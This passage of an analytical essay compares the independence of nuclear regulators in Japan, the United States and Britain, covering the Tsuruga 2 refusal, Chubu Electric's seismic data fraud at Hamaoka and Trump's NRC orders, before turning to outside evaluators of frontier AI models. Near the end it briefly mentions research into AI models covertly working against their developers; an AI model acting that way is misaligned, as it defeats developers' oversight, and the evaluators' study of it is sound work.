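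The act's supplementary provisions, in an older translation by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, bar the regulator's officials from transferring to any government body that promotes nuclear energy. This "no-return rule" was meant to stop the rotation that had weakened NISA, since an official who can never go back has less reason to please former colleagues. For the first five years, the law allowed exceptions on "unavoidable grounds", taking an official's motivation and competence into account. The Diet's commission wanted no exceptions, but the new agency needed hundreds of experienced people in 2012 and could hardly have recruited them all from outside METI.

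The no-return rule doesn't stop METI officials from joining the NRA and bringing their views with them. The rule on jobs in industry is vague. It restricts re-employment that might make citizens doubt an official's fairness, but it doesn't name the employers or set a cooling-off period.

Reappointment is another weak point in the regulator's independence. A prime minister needs a reason and the approval of both houses of the Diet to dismiss a commissioner, but can simply let the commissioner's term expire and nominate someone else.

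The supplementary provisions also addressed the lack of expertise. They directed the government to abolish the separate organisation that had supplied NISA with technical support and move its staff into the NRA, which happened in 2014. They also called for better pay for specialists, a training centre and recruitment from foreign universities. These measures affect *p*, the reviewer's estimate of the danger, rather than what the reviewer stands to lose by refusing. They matter because a reviewer with a secure job may still be unable to follow the applicant's calculations.

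### Twenty-seven applications

Every reactor in Japan had stopped by May 2012. Owners could restart a reactor only after showing that it met new standards, which took effect in July 2013. By the end of July 2025, utilities had applied for reviews of 27 reactors, including two under construction. The NRA had approved 18, refused one and was still reviewing eight. Fifteen reactors had restarted by early 2026, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026).

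The NRA had refused one of the 19 applications it had decided, or about 5%. That figure leaves out reactors that utilities never submitted for review. Apart from the ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, utilities permanently closed 11 reactors after the accident. Most were old or small, and upgrading them to the new standards would have cost too much. Some of them would probably have failed the review, but nobody can say how many.

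Review times varied widely. On 8 July 2013 Kyushu Electric applied to restart two reactors at its Sendai plant, and Hokkaido Electric applied to restart Tomari 3. The NRA approved the Sendai reactors in 14 months and Tomari 3 in 12 years. The reviewers and the standards were the same, so the difference came largely from the sites and the applicants. Hokkaido Electric had few earthquake specialists and struggled for years to show that a fault beneath the plant was inactive.

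The NRA's refusal rate leaves out some of its decisions against utilities. In April 2019, several utilities said they would miss the deadline for building backup control facilities against terrorist attacks, and the NRA declined to extend it. As a result, Kyushu Electric had to shut down a working reactor at Sendai in March 2020. In 2021, the NRA barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of poor security, and kept the ban in place until December 2023. Both decisions cost utilities far more than the early shutdown that the NRC had hesitated to order at Davis-Besse, and the NRA upheld both when the utilities complained.

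### The refusal of Tsuruga 2

The only reactor the NRA refused was Tsuruga 2, on the coast of the Sea of Japan. The new standards forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, defined as one that may have moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. In 2013 an expert panel convened by the NRA concluded that a fault under the reactor was probably active. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, disagreed and applied for a review in November 2015.

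In 2020 NRA staff noticed that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples from the site. In some places it had changed "unconsolidated" material, which can be a sign of recent movement, to "consolidated". The company said it had updated the descriptions after further analysis and had not meant to mislead anyone. The NRA suspended the review in 2021 and again in 2023 after finding more errors, then gave the company until the end of August 2023 to submit a corrected application.

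The final dispute concerned another fault, called K, about 300 metres north of the reactor. Japan Atomic Power argued that the fault was inactive and did not continue under the building. In July 2024 the reviewers decided that the company had proved neither point. The commissioners approved a draft refusal in August and, after a public consultation, refused the application on 13 November 2024.

Tsuruga 2 failed its review because the company, which bore the burden of proof, had not ruled out that the fault was active. The NRA did not establish that it was. The reactor might have passed if the NRA had needed absolute proof of danger, the standard that the Inspector General criticised after Davis-Besse. The Japanese rule protects a reviewer who has doubts but no proof, though it may also fail some safe reactors, because decisive evidence of a fault's age does not survive at every site.

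The refusal was expensive for Japan Atomic Power, which had only one other reactor it could hope to restart, and for the large Japanese utilities that own most of the company. But it did not reduce the electricity supply, because Tsuruga 2 had been idle since 2011. The company can apply again and has said it intends to.

### Fraud at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands in the area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench. The company applied to restart reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015. In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved Chubu's "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake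 risks* gives the figure as 1,200 gal.

Chubu had told the NRA that it simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and chose the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees actually picked the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

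The trick was hard to detect because the 20 waves were consistent with one another. If the strength of honestly simulated waves varies with a standard deviation of one unit, the average of 20 such waves would normally fall within about half a unit of the true average, and would almost never be a whole unit too low. But to notice such a gap, a reviewer would have to know the true average, which would mean seeing every simulation the company had run or running new ones. The NRA saw only what Chubu had selected at Hamaoka, whereas at Tsuruga it could compare old and new versions of the same record.

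A whistleblower contacted the NRA in February 2025. NRA staff interviewed the whistleblower and held several meetings with the company, which admitted the misconduct that December, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* adds that after the interviews began, the company tried to hide what it had done, partly by overwriting the selected data. The NRA suspended the review in late December, and on 7 January 2026 its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the agency would scrap it.

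The lawyers' committee reported in September that employees had felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart. Staff had raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Jiji Press' *浜岡３、４号機の審査申請取り下げ* quotes the committee, in Japanese, as saying that the company had its own "theory of justification" for dismissing anything that hindered an early restart.

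Insulating the reviewer from pressure has a side effect that the threshold rule does not include. Managers who cannot hurry the reviewer may press their own engineers instead, and the reviewer then receives false evidence. But slow reviews cannot fully explain the falsification, which began no later than about 2012, before Chubu had applied for anything.

Chubu withdrew both applications on 25 September 2026. The NRA said this was the first time misconduct had led to a withdrawal. The NRA has therefore still issued only one refusal. The company plans to prevent a recurrence and then apply again. On 27 October, a court in Shizuoka dismissed a lawsuit by 31 residents seeking to keep the plant closed. According to Jiji Press' *浜岡差し止め、訴えを却下*, the judge found that Chubu had in effect obtained the NRA's assessment by deception, but that a restart had become so unlikely that there was nothing left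 to forbid. The residents' lawyers said they would appeal.

On 6 November, METI ordered Chubu Electric to improve its operations, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. Chubu submitted its plan on 26 November and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked Satoru Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, to return half his pay for six months. A former head of the nuclear civil engineering department must return half of two years' salary. The president and chairman had already resigned.

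### The vote on reactor lifetimes

Tsuruga and Hamaoka tested the NRA's independence from companies. A proposal to extend reactor lifetimes was a better test of its independence from the government in 2023. Since 2012 the law had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine had raised fuel prices, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to consider longer lifetimes. METI proposed to stop counting time a reactor had spent shut down for safety reviews or court orders. The limit would move from the law that the NRA enforced to one that METI enforced. The NRA would inspect ageing reactors after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

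The government wanted a bill ready for the Diet early in 2023. On 8 February the commissioners put off a decision because one of them, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected. Five days later they approved the new inspection system by four votes to one. Ishiwatari said that no new scientific or technical finding had prompted the change and that it would not improve safety. He also said that the longer the NRA spent on a strict review, the older the reactor would be when it closed, so a reactor that went through a 12-year review could run until 72 years after it first started. Tomoyuki Sugiyama, who voted in favour, complained that the commissioners had been rushed to meet an outside deadline.

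Yamanaka defended the change by arguing that how long a reactor may run is a question of energy policy, and that the NRA's job is to judge whether a reactor is safe at a given age. This was a good argument, since forty years was never a precise boundary between safe and unsafe, and an inspection every ten years could catch a bad reactor that a fixed limit would allow to run. The change may even take some pressure off reviewers, because a utility no longer loses part of a reactor's operating life while it waits for them. But the commission had no legal deadline and did not need to decide in February, and most of its members still kept to the government's timetable.

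The preparations for the change were more troubling than the vote. In December 2022 a citizens' group revealed that NRA officials had held unpublicised meetings with METI about the change before the commissioners discussed it. The NRA's practice of publishing records of its staff's meetings covered utilities but not other ministries. The Diet's commission had recommended in 2012 that the regulator keep and disclose minutes of its meetings with bodies that promote nuclear power, but the NRA adopted a similar rule only after the group revealed the METI meetings.

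The bill became law in May 2023 and allowed reactors to run beyond 60 years, as *原子力発電所マップ2026* (2026) records.

### Commissioners who were not reappointed

Ishiwatari left the NRA in September 2024, at the end of his second term, and the government replaced him with a seismologist, Koshun Yamaoka. He had served for ten years, which is a long time, so his departure is weak evidence of punishment. He had led the geological review of Tsuruga 2, and the commission confirmed its rejection of the reactor two months after he left.

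An earlier change looks more political. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist and one of the first commissioners, served one of the two-year terms that the law set to stagger later appointments. Utilities and lawmakers in the governing Liberal Democratic Party complained that his earthquake reviews were too strict, and the government did not reappoint him in 2014. One of that year's two new commissioners, Satoru Tanaka, was a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry. The other, the geologist Ishiwatari, took over the earthquake reviews and was no easier on the utilities.

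### Pressure to go faster

Utilities, business groups and Liberal Democratic lawmakers have complained for years that the NRA is too slow. Government policy now also favours greater use of nuclear power. The energy plan of February 2025 dropped a promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power and called for using existing plants as much as possible, partly because new data centres need electricity. In July 2026 the government announced that it would replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

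The complaint has substance, because Japan burned more imported fuel while its reactors stood idle, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which increased deaths during cold weather, and that these deaths outnumbered those caused by the accident itself. Their estimate covers the whole shutdown, including the first two years, when the NRA either did not exist or had no standards for approving a plant. Its slow reviews therefore account for only part of the harm.

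The NRA is also not always the main obstacle to a restart. It approved reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in December 2017, but the reactor did not restart until January 2026. A deadline for the NRA would not have shortened the delays caused by TEPCO's security failures or by the wait for the governor of Niigata's consent, which came in November 2025.

The Hamaoka case complicates the arguments for both longer and shorter reviews. Reviewers approved Chubu's ground motion nine and a half years after its first application, without discovering that the company had chosen its seismic waves in advance. A shorter review would probably have missed this too. Rerunning a sample of the simulations would have taken far less time and had a better chance of catching the fraud.

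## Nuclear licensing since 2024: fixed deadlines and political control

The United States, which has not had a serious nuclear accident in decades, has been loosening the protections around its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whereas Japan strengthened its regulator after an accident. Since February 2025 President Donald Trump has required White House review of the NRC's rules, limited the time it may spend reviewing a reactor, dismissed a commissioner and let companies run test reactors without an NRC licence. He argues that reviewers insulated from outside pressure become too slow and too cautious.

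### Why reformers wanted a faster regulator

Trump set out the complaint in the White House's *Executive Order 14300*, which he signed on 23 May 2025. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. It has authorised far fewer since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm this did to the economy and the country's position in the world. He added that other energy sources also do harm, such as pollution. In terms of the threshold rule, he accused the NRC of counting *H*, the loss from a false acceptance, and leaving out most of *D*, the loss from a false rejection.

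The reactor count does not show that the NRC was the cause. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that safety advocates blame cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025), written by three former NRC chairs, points out that the agency has licensed about 50 reactors to operate since 1979. Both counts can be right because companies began nearly all of those 50 before 1979 and then almost stopped ordering new ones.

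Trump also accused the NRC of prolonging reviews to collect more hourly fees. The argument is weak because an extra hour billed to one applicant mostly reduces what other licensees pay.

There is better evidence that the commissioners were slow. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, calculates in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that since 2019 they have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60. They finished only a fifth of their votes on time. Other supporters of nuclear power told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the changes in 2026, that some rules suit only large conventional plants. A required fence height, for example, may make little sense for a small underground reactor.

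Congress had acted on these complaints before Trump returned to office. It passed the ADVANCE Act with broad support from both parties, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act requires the NRC to license reactors efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. It also authorises hiring incentives, creates prizes to cover early applicants' licensing costs, and lowers hourly fees for advanced reactors. Those fees fell by more than half in October 2025. *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the NRC had completed 33 of the 36 tasks the act required. Greenwald heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes nuclear energy.

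Greenwald's best example of faster work is TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, whose construction permit took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. Her figure evidently covers only the staff's review, because TerraPower applied in March 2024 and received the permit in March 2026. The review began more than a year before Trump's order, so the order cannot be the only reason it finished early.

### The orders of 2025

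The first order, in February 2025, applied to every independent agency. The NRC must now submit its rules and guidance to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). If the office considers a rule significant, it reviews the draft before the public sees it. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides when it and the office cannot agree. Previously, a majority of the five commissioners made the final decision.

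Executive Order 14300 followed in May. It requires the NRC to:

- decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running
- propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18, which meant by 23 November 2026
- cut its staff, though some teams, including those that license new reactors, may grow
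- consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security as well as safety
- reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size
- reduce its outside committee of safety experts to the legal minimum
- create a faster route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested.

The order gives no value for cheap electricity or an industrial lead, so reviewers have to guess how much additional risk these benefits justify. An elected president has a better claim than a reactor engineer to decide what they are worth to the country. After Davis-Besse, Meserve defended the NRC by saying that it considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety. A reviewer who follows the new instruction will find it harder to keep safety and costs separate.

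Revising the regulations may matter more than putting pressure on individual reviewers. According to Stein, the commission has no authority to refuse a licence to a reactor that meets its requirements. If the requirements become looser, a reviewer can apply them honestly, without fearing for their job, and still approve a reactor that the old rules would have stopped. That approval would be a false acceptance only if the old rules were protecting people.

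### What happens when the time runs out

Executive Order 14300 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make a "final decision" by the deadline. The NRC can still refuse, and an unfinished review does not become an approval. The penalty for lateness is financial, because the NRC must set a fixed cap on the hourly fees it recovers. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency has to pay for further work from the rest of its budget. The NRC proposed such caps in March 2026, and its final fee rule took effect on 17 August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

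A reviewer who still has doubts near the deadline can refuse the application, approve it with conditions, or finish late. The new regulations should allow the NRC to stop the clock only for "applicant failure". That gives the staff more time when the company has not answered a question, but not when it has answered everything and they want another month to check the answers with their own calculations.

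The review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee shows how the exception can work. The French company Orano wanted an accelerated review, partly because its design resembled a plant the NRC had already examined. The NRC planned to finish by 30 April 2027. Its staff asked for more information three times in the summer of 2026, and Orano answered about half of the questions before requesting more time. In October the NRC called the plant's structural design criteria a "high-impact technical issue" and found fewer similarities to the earlier plant than it had expected. It now expects to finish its technical review in June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). The case concerns an enrichment plant rather than a reactor, but it is evidence that staff could still delay a project in a favoured industry when its application was incomplete.

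The threshold rule gives a rough estimate of what the public loses when a reviewer cannot get more time. In the earlier example of a further safety test, with *D* = 1 and *H* = 99, if the chance that the system is unsafe is 1%, the expected loss with the test is about 0.2. Without the test, it is about 1, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects.

Which error a hurried reviewer makes depends on who will blame them. A drug reviewer who runs out of time can return the application to the company at little risk to the agency's reputation. But refusing a reactor would be rare and conspicuous. The order also requires a process that a "reasonably diligent applicant" can complete successfully in the time allowed, so an NRC manager who refused such an applicant might have to explain why the process had failed. This adds to *D* and makes a doubtful approval more attractive than a doubtful refusal.

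The same timetable now applies to people who challenge a licence. A rule the NRC published on 3 November 2026 requires hearings to begin as soon as practicable and judges to meet strict completion dates (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). After public comment, the NRC dropped two of its stricter proposals, including one that would have limited which non-lawyers could represent objectors.

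### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025, the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair of the NRC, by email. His term was due to run until 2029. According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson had recently spoken in public about the agency's independence and against cuts to the federal workforce.

The White House cited none of the legal grounds for dismissing a commissioner. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", and that Trump could remove employees of his own executive branch. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress may restrict the president's power to remove members of independent commissions. That protection was already weak by June 2025. Three weeks before Hanson's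 dismissal, the Court had let Trump keep dismissed members of two other federal boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

A fixed term protects commissioners only if they expect to complete it. In September 2025 the two remaining Democrats told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them at any time if they crossed him, including over safety rules. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private meeting at Columbia University where former commissioners and senior staff discussed the dismissal. One unnamed speaker said the dismissal had intimidated people throughout the agency. Another thought staff might stop expecting managers to support an unpopular finding.

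A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned the same summer. She had long argued for lighter regulation, and she gave family reasons for leaving (Axios, 2025). Unnamed people told Camacho that she was angry about a White House meeting where an official made clear that the energy secretary was in charge of the NRC. They also said she resented not becoming chair, so her departure is ambiguous evidence of political pressure. In December the Senate confirmed two new commissioners, giving Republicans a three-to-two majority, within the legal limit for one party.

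### A second route through the Department of Energy

Another of the May orders allowed companies to build test reactors with authorization from the Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear power, instead of a licence from the NRC. Trump wanted three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four did, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), and a fifth followed in August. The companies built some of them in less than a year. But these were physics tests, and none of the five has yet produced evidence about how such a reactor behaves during months at full power.

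The fifth company was Oklo. In 2022 the NRC had denied Oklo's first application, for a different reactor, because the application lacked information. Chris Wright served on Oklo's board until the Senate confirmed him as energy secretary in 2025. One participant at the Columbia meeting objected that the new route lets applicants choose their regulator, as American banks can. The choice is narrower than a bank's, because the DOE route does not by itself permit a company to sell electricity from a commercial plant.

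The DOE also faced less scrutiny than the NRC would have when it wrote its safety rules for these reactors. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (January 2026) revealed that the department had revised them without public notice. According to ProPublica, the department had shared the new versions with the companies first. Hanson, by then a former commissioner, told NPR that relaxing the standards in secret would not create the trust that nuclear power needs.

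A company that has tested its design under the DOE still needs the NRC's approval before it can operate commercially. The best-known allegation of political pressure concerns this second review. *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) cites three unnamed people who knew of a May 2025 meeting. They said that Adam Blake, whom the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team) had sent to the NRC, expected the agency to approve whatever the DOE or the Pentagon had approved. Two of the three said he used the words "rubber stamp".

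In September David Wright, who had been the NRC's chairman at the time, confirmed to a Senate committee that someone had used the phrase. He attributed it to Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government through DOGE, and said he had replied that the NRC did not rubber-stamp anything. Another unnamed person told Camacho that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen had only suggested that NRC staff join the DOE's reviews so the two agencies could work at the same time. The accounts disagree about the speaker, the date and the meaning. Wright's testimony is the strongest because he attended the meeting and gave his name.

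Cohen was less ambiguous at a meeting he led that summer at a government laboratory in Idaho. According to meeting records reviewed by ProPublica, he told DOE staff to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do". He may have been boasting, and the remark does not prove that anyone at the NRC obeyed him.

The resulting rule preserves more of the NRC's role than either remark suggests. Applicants can use a DOE or military authorisation as evidence, but they must explain how it satisfies the NRC's own requirements and account for any change in the design, site or assumptions. After objections from the Union of Concerned Scientists and others, the agency added a clause confirming that its safety standards stay the same. It also stated that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor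 license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

Trump's order, however, directs the NRC to examine only new risks, not those the other departments have already addressed. It therefore discourages an NRC engineer from asking about an old risk that the engineer thinks the DOE misjudged, even though a regulation supports asking. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, told Camacho that he welcomed staff guidance that lets NRC employees observe DOE reviews. He said the real test would be what the NRC did with a design the DOE had already approved.

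### China, exports and electricity for AI

In the first paragraph of Executive Order 14300, Trump wrote that nuclear power could free the country from dependence on geopolitical rivals and supply industries such as artificial intelligence. Amazon, Google and Meta have backed small reactors to power data centres. Rick Perry, a former energy secretary, told Camacho and Behr that China was building 22 reactors "to power the future of AI" while America was building none. Perry's company had just applied to the NRC to license a large nuclear complex in Texas.

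If a shortage of electricity is limiting an important industry, the true *D* is larger than reviewers used to assume. But shortening the review by a month adds a month of electricity only if nothing else is delaying the plant. Orano said the longer review of its enrichment plant would not delay operations, which it expects to begin in 2031. A developer that still lacks fuel, finance or a finished design gains little from an earlier licence.

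Competition can also be an argument for a strict regulator. Burns and colleagues describe an NRC licence as a stamp of approval that helps American companies sell reactors abroad, especially to countries that have never had a reactor. If foreign governments believed that the NRC cut corners, those companies would lose an advantage over Chinese and Russian suppliers. Neither side has quantified its claim, so a reviewer cannot tell from these arguments whether to raise or lower the threshold.

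Some of the companies that stood to benefit from the policy also helped shape it. ProPublica saw documents showing that leaders of many nuclear start-ups received drafts of the May orders and could suggest changes. Castagno (2026), in *DOGE Operative Behind Nuclear Safety Rollbacks Sat on Industry-Backed VC Board*, reports that the DOGE official who led the work on the orders was then on the board of a venture capital firm with nuclear industry backers.

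In Scientific American's *Killing a Nuclear Watchdog’s Independence Threatens Disaster*, three nuclear engineers had already accused the White House of "regulatory capture" over the February order. They meant capture by the president's office, whereas Carpenter and Moss define it as capture by industry. The draft orders are evidence that industry tried to shift the policy, but they do not establish that the start-ups caused the change, for which Trump had his own reasons, or that the public will be worse off. The industry was also divided. One former official at the Columbia meeting thought that TerraPower and other companies already working with the NRC were content with the agency, and that the pressure had come from start-ups that avoided it.

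### Staff who left and staff who stayed

ProPublica counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. Nearly 350 people had joined in the last year of the Biden administration. Losses were especially heavy among people with at least ten years' experience and in the teams responsible for reactor safety. Camacho reports that about a third of those who left accepted a government-wide buyout, and the rest resigned or lost their jobs. The agency's most senior official, Mirela Gavrilas, and its chief lawyer were among those who left.

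Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts in 2027. The loss of experienced staff affects *p*, the estimate of the danger, because inexperienced reviewers are more likely to overlook a fault or accept an applicant's explanation of it. They also need more time to review an application, and the order has shortened the time allowed.

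The evidence that the remaining staff are afraid to object is weaker. An unnamed official working on the new rules told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising anything the industry or the White House might dislike. Others asked ProPublica for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the DOE or the White House. However, two DOE officials told him that Blake had never instructed commissioners how to vote on a particular matter. Even if all these people are honest, reporters are more likely to hear from those who are unhappy, so anonymous interviews can't establish how common the fear is in the way a survey of the whole staff could.

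Scott Morris is a more useful source because he gave his name and supports much of the policy. He worked at the NRC for more than 32 years, retired in 2025 as its second most senior career official in operations, and voted for Trump twice. He told ProPublica that political appointees were now in a position to significantly influence decisions, which he called dangerous. Greenwald, who also wants faster licensing, told ProPublica that the administration should restore more of the agency's independence.

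The commission's disagreements have also become less visible to the public. NRC commissioners used to explain their votes in writing, which put dissents on the public record and made it harder for the majority to ignore a safety objection. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the NRC was no longer publishing all of these votes, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). White trusted the agency but wanted to be able to check its work. Participants at the Columbia meeting feared that the votes on new rules might stay secret for 20 years or more.

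### Results by November 2026

A year after the order, the NRC (2026) listed its achievements. It had issued TerraPower's permit, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. It had also renewed the licences of 18 reactors for another 20 years, including one at the Robinson plant in South Carolina after a review of under 12 months. Greenwald expected two more construction permits to take 17 and 18.5 months.

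These times are short by the NRC's past standards, but it will take years of operation to find out whether the reviews were also sound. An agency's press release naturally lists approvals, so this one is no evidence of how often staff refused an application or talked an applicant out of making one. Maria Korsnick, head of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, argues that efficiency can improve safety by concentrating reviewers on the most important risks. That is plausible when renewing a familiar reactor's licence, but harder to assume for a new design whose most important risks the reviewers have yet to identify.

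The agency had less success with its own deadline. By May 2026 it was working on 33 sets of rules at once, compared with the usual 3 to 6 a year, and trying to finish in about two years work that normally takes five to seven. In March its officials had said they were on target to finish by 23 November, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Two months later the new chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some rules might be late. He denied that the NRC was rushing and said that many of the changes had been under discussion for a very long time.

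The NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules by May and seven by August, and it completed the rule on contested hearings in the autumn. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timetable of 1 September listed planned dates in 2027 for at least 14 of the order's rules, including the most important for safety. The NRC expected to publish new radiation limits on 17 February and new rules for licensing and inspecting reactors on 26 February.

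Part of the delay came from the White House. One minor financial rule had been with the reviewing office for 358 days by September, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). A rule on fusion machines, which the commissioners had been ready to publish in May 2025, was still there the following February. Greenwald complained to Camacho that the administration was adding procedures that slowed the work while cutting the time for experts and the public to comment.

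The order contains no penalty for a late rule, and the old regulations stay in force until the NRC replaces them. Lateness therefore has milder consequences for a rule than for a reactor review, where fee caps apply, but a hasty rule could affect every reactor in the country.

### How independent was the NRC before?

In July 2025 Burns and colleagues warned that the changes were "a recipe for corner-cutting at best and catastrophe at worst". They accept that the NRC can become more efficient, and say that it was already doing so. They object that the deadlines apply even to designs with safety problems that nobody has evaluated before, and that the staff cuts come just as the work increases. They also fear that the public will turn against nuclear power if a safety agency seems to put speed first. As evidence for the old system, they cite 50 years without a radiation death from a civilian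 reactor, although a regulator that was too cautious would have had the same record.

Stein replies that the NRC was never fully independent. Presidents choose the commissioners and approve the agency's budget, and several have appointed people to tighten or loosen the rules. Congress has forced the NRC to withdraw a policy. Individual commissioners have blocked decisions for political reasons by refusing to vote. In 2011 four commissioners complained to the White House that their chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating staff. President Obama's office told them to seek outside help and quietly pressed Jaczko to resign, which he did seven months later. Stein thinks the president had good grounds to dismiss Jaczko and should have done so.

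Stein is right that political influence is old and that some of it is legitimate, but the older forms mostly worked slowly. A president who disliked a commissioner's views usually had to wait for the term to end and then get the Senate to confirm a successor. Now the president can remove the commissioner within a day and decide the wording of individual safety rules. Stein considers it critical to keep outside pressure from reaching technical decisions, and he relies on protections inside the agency to do this, particularly the staff's independent judgement and the separate reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

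Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) in 1957 to have recognised experts check the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff in public. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the committee will concentrate on issues that are "novel or noteworthy". It will no longer receive every application to renew a licence, review the NRC's safety research every three years, or be able to demand a reply when it recommends a new rule. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

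There are good reasons to spare the experts routine work, and both Greenwald's group and the committee's chairman support concentrating on new problems. The NRC estimates the saving at only about $390,000 a year, so the main benefit must be speed. The risk lies in deciding in advance which applications are routine. At Davis-Besse, the danger came from a form of corrosion that the staff had not thought to analyse, in an old reactor of a familiar type.

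### Britain's taskforce

Britain has had the same argument without dismissing anyone. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, so it too can be accused of gaining financially from long reviews. In 2025 the government appointed a taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the country's competition authority. The taskforce reported in November that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations, and blamed a fragmented system that encouraged excessive caution.

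The taskforce made 47 recommendations, including that a single commission take the final decision where several regulators now have a say. When several bodies can each delay a project and none is responsible for the total cost, each can add a small precaution that seems reasonable by itself. The American deadlines don't address this problem. A single commission would have to compare the total cost with the total benefit, but a minister or an applicant would also have only one body to pressure.

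## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Even a nuclear regulator in a hurry can withhold a reactor's licence, but the outside organisations that examine the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have no such power. They can enter a company only if invited, and the company can release its model whatever they conclude. In September 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to let such evaluators work inside their offices with much the same access as employees. The terms they then agreed show in unusual detail what reviewers without legal powers can obtain from companies.

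Many of these reviewers work for small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, and it has worked with another non-profit, Redwood Research. Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Commercial firms now do this work too, including Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

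### Pressure without instructions

METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company that dislikes a METR report therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can deny METR future access, which METR needs for most of its evaluation work. In the threshold rule, the loss *F* that a reviewer suffers by rejecting a claim can be future access as well as income.

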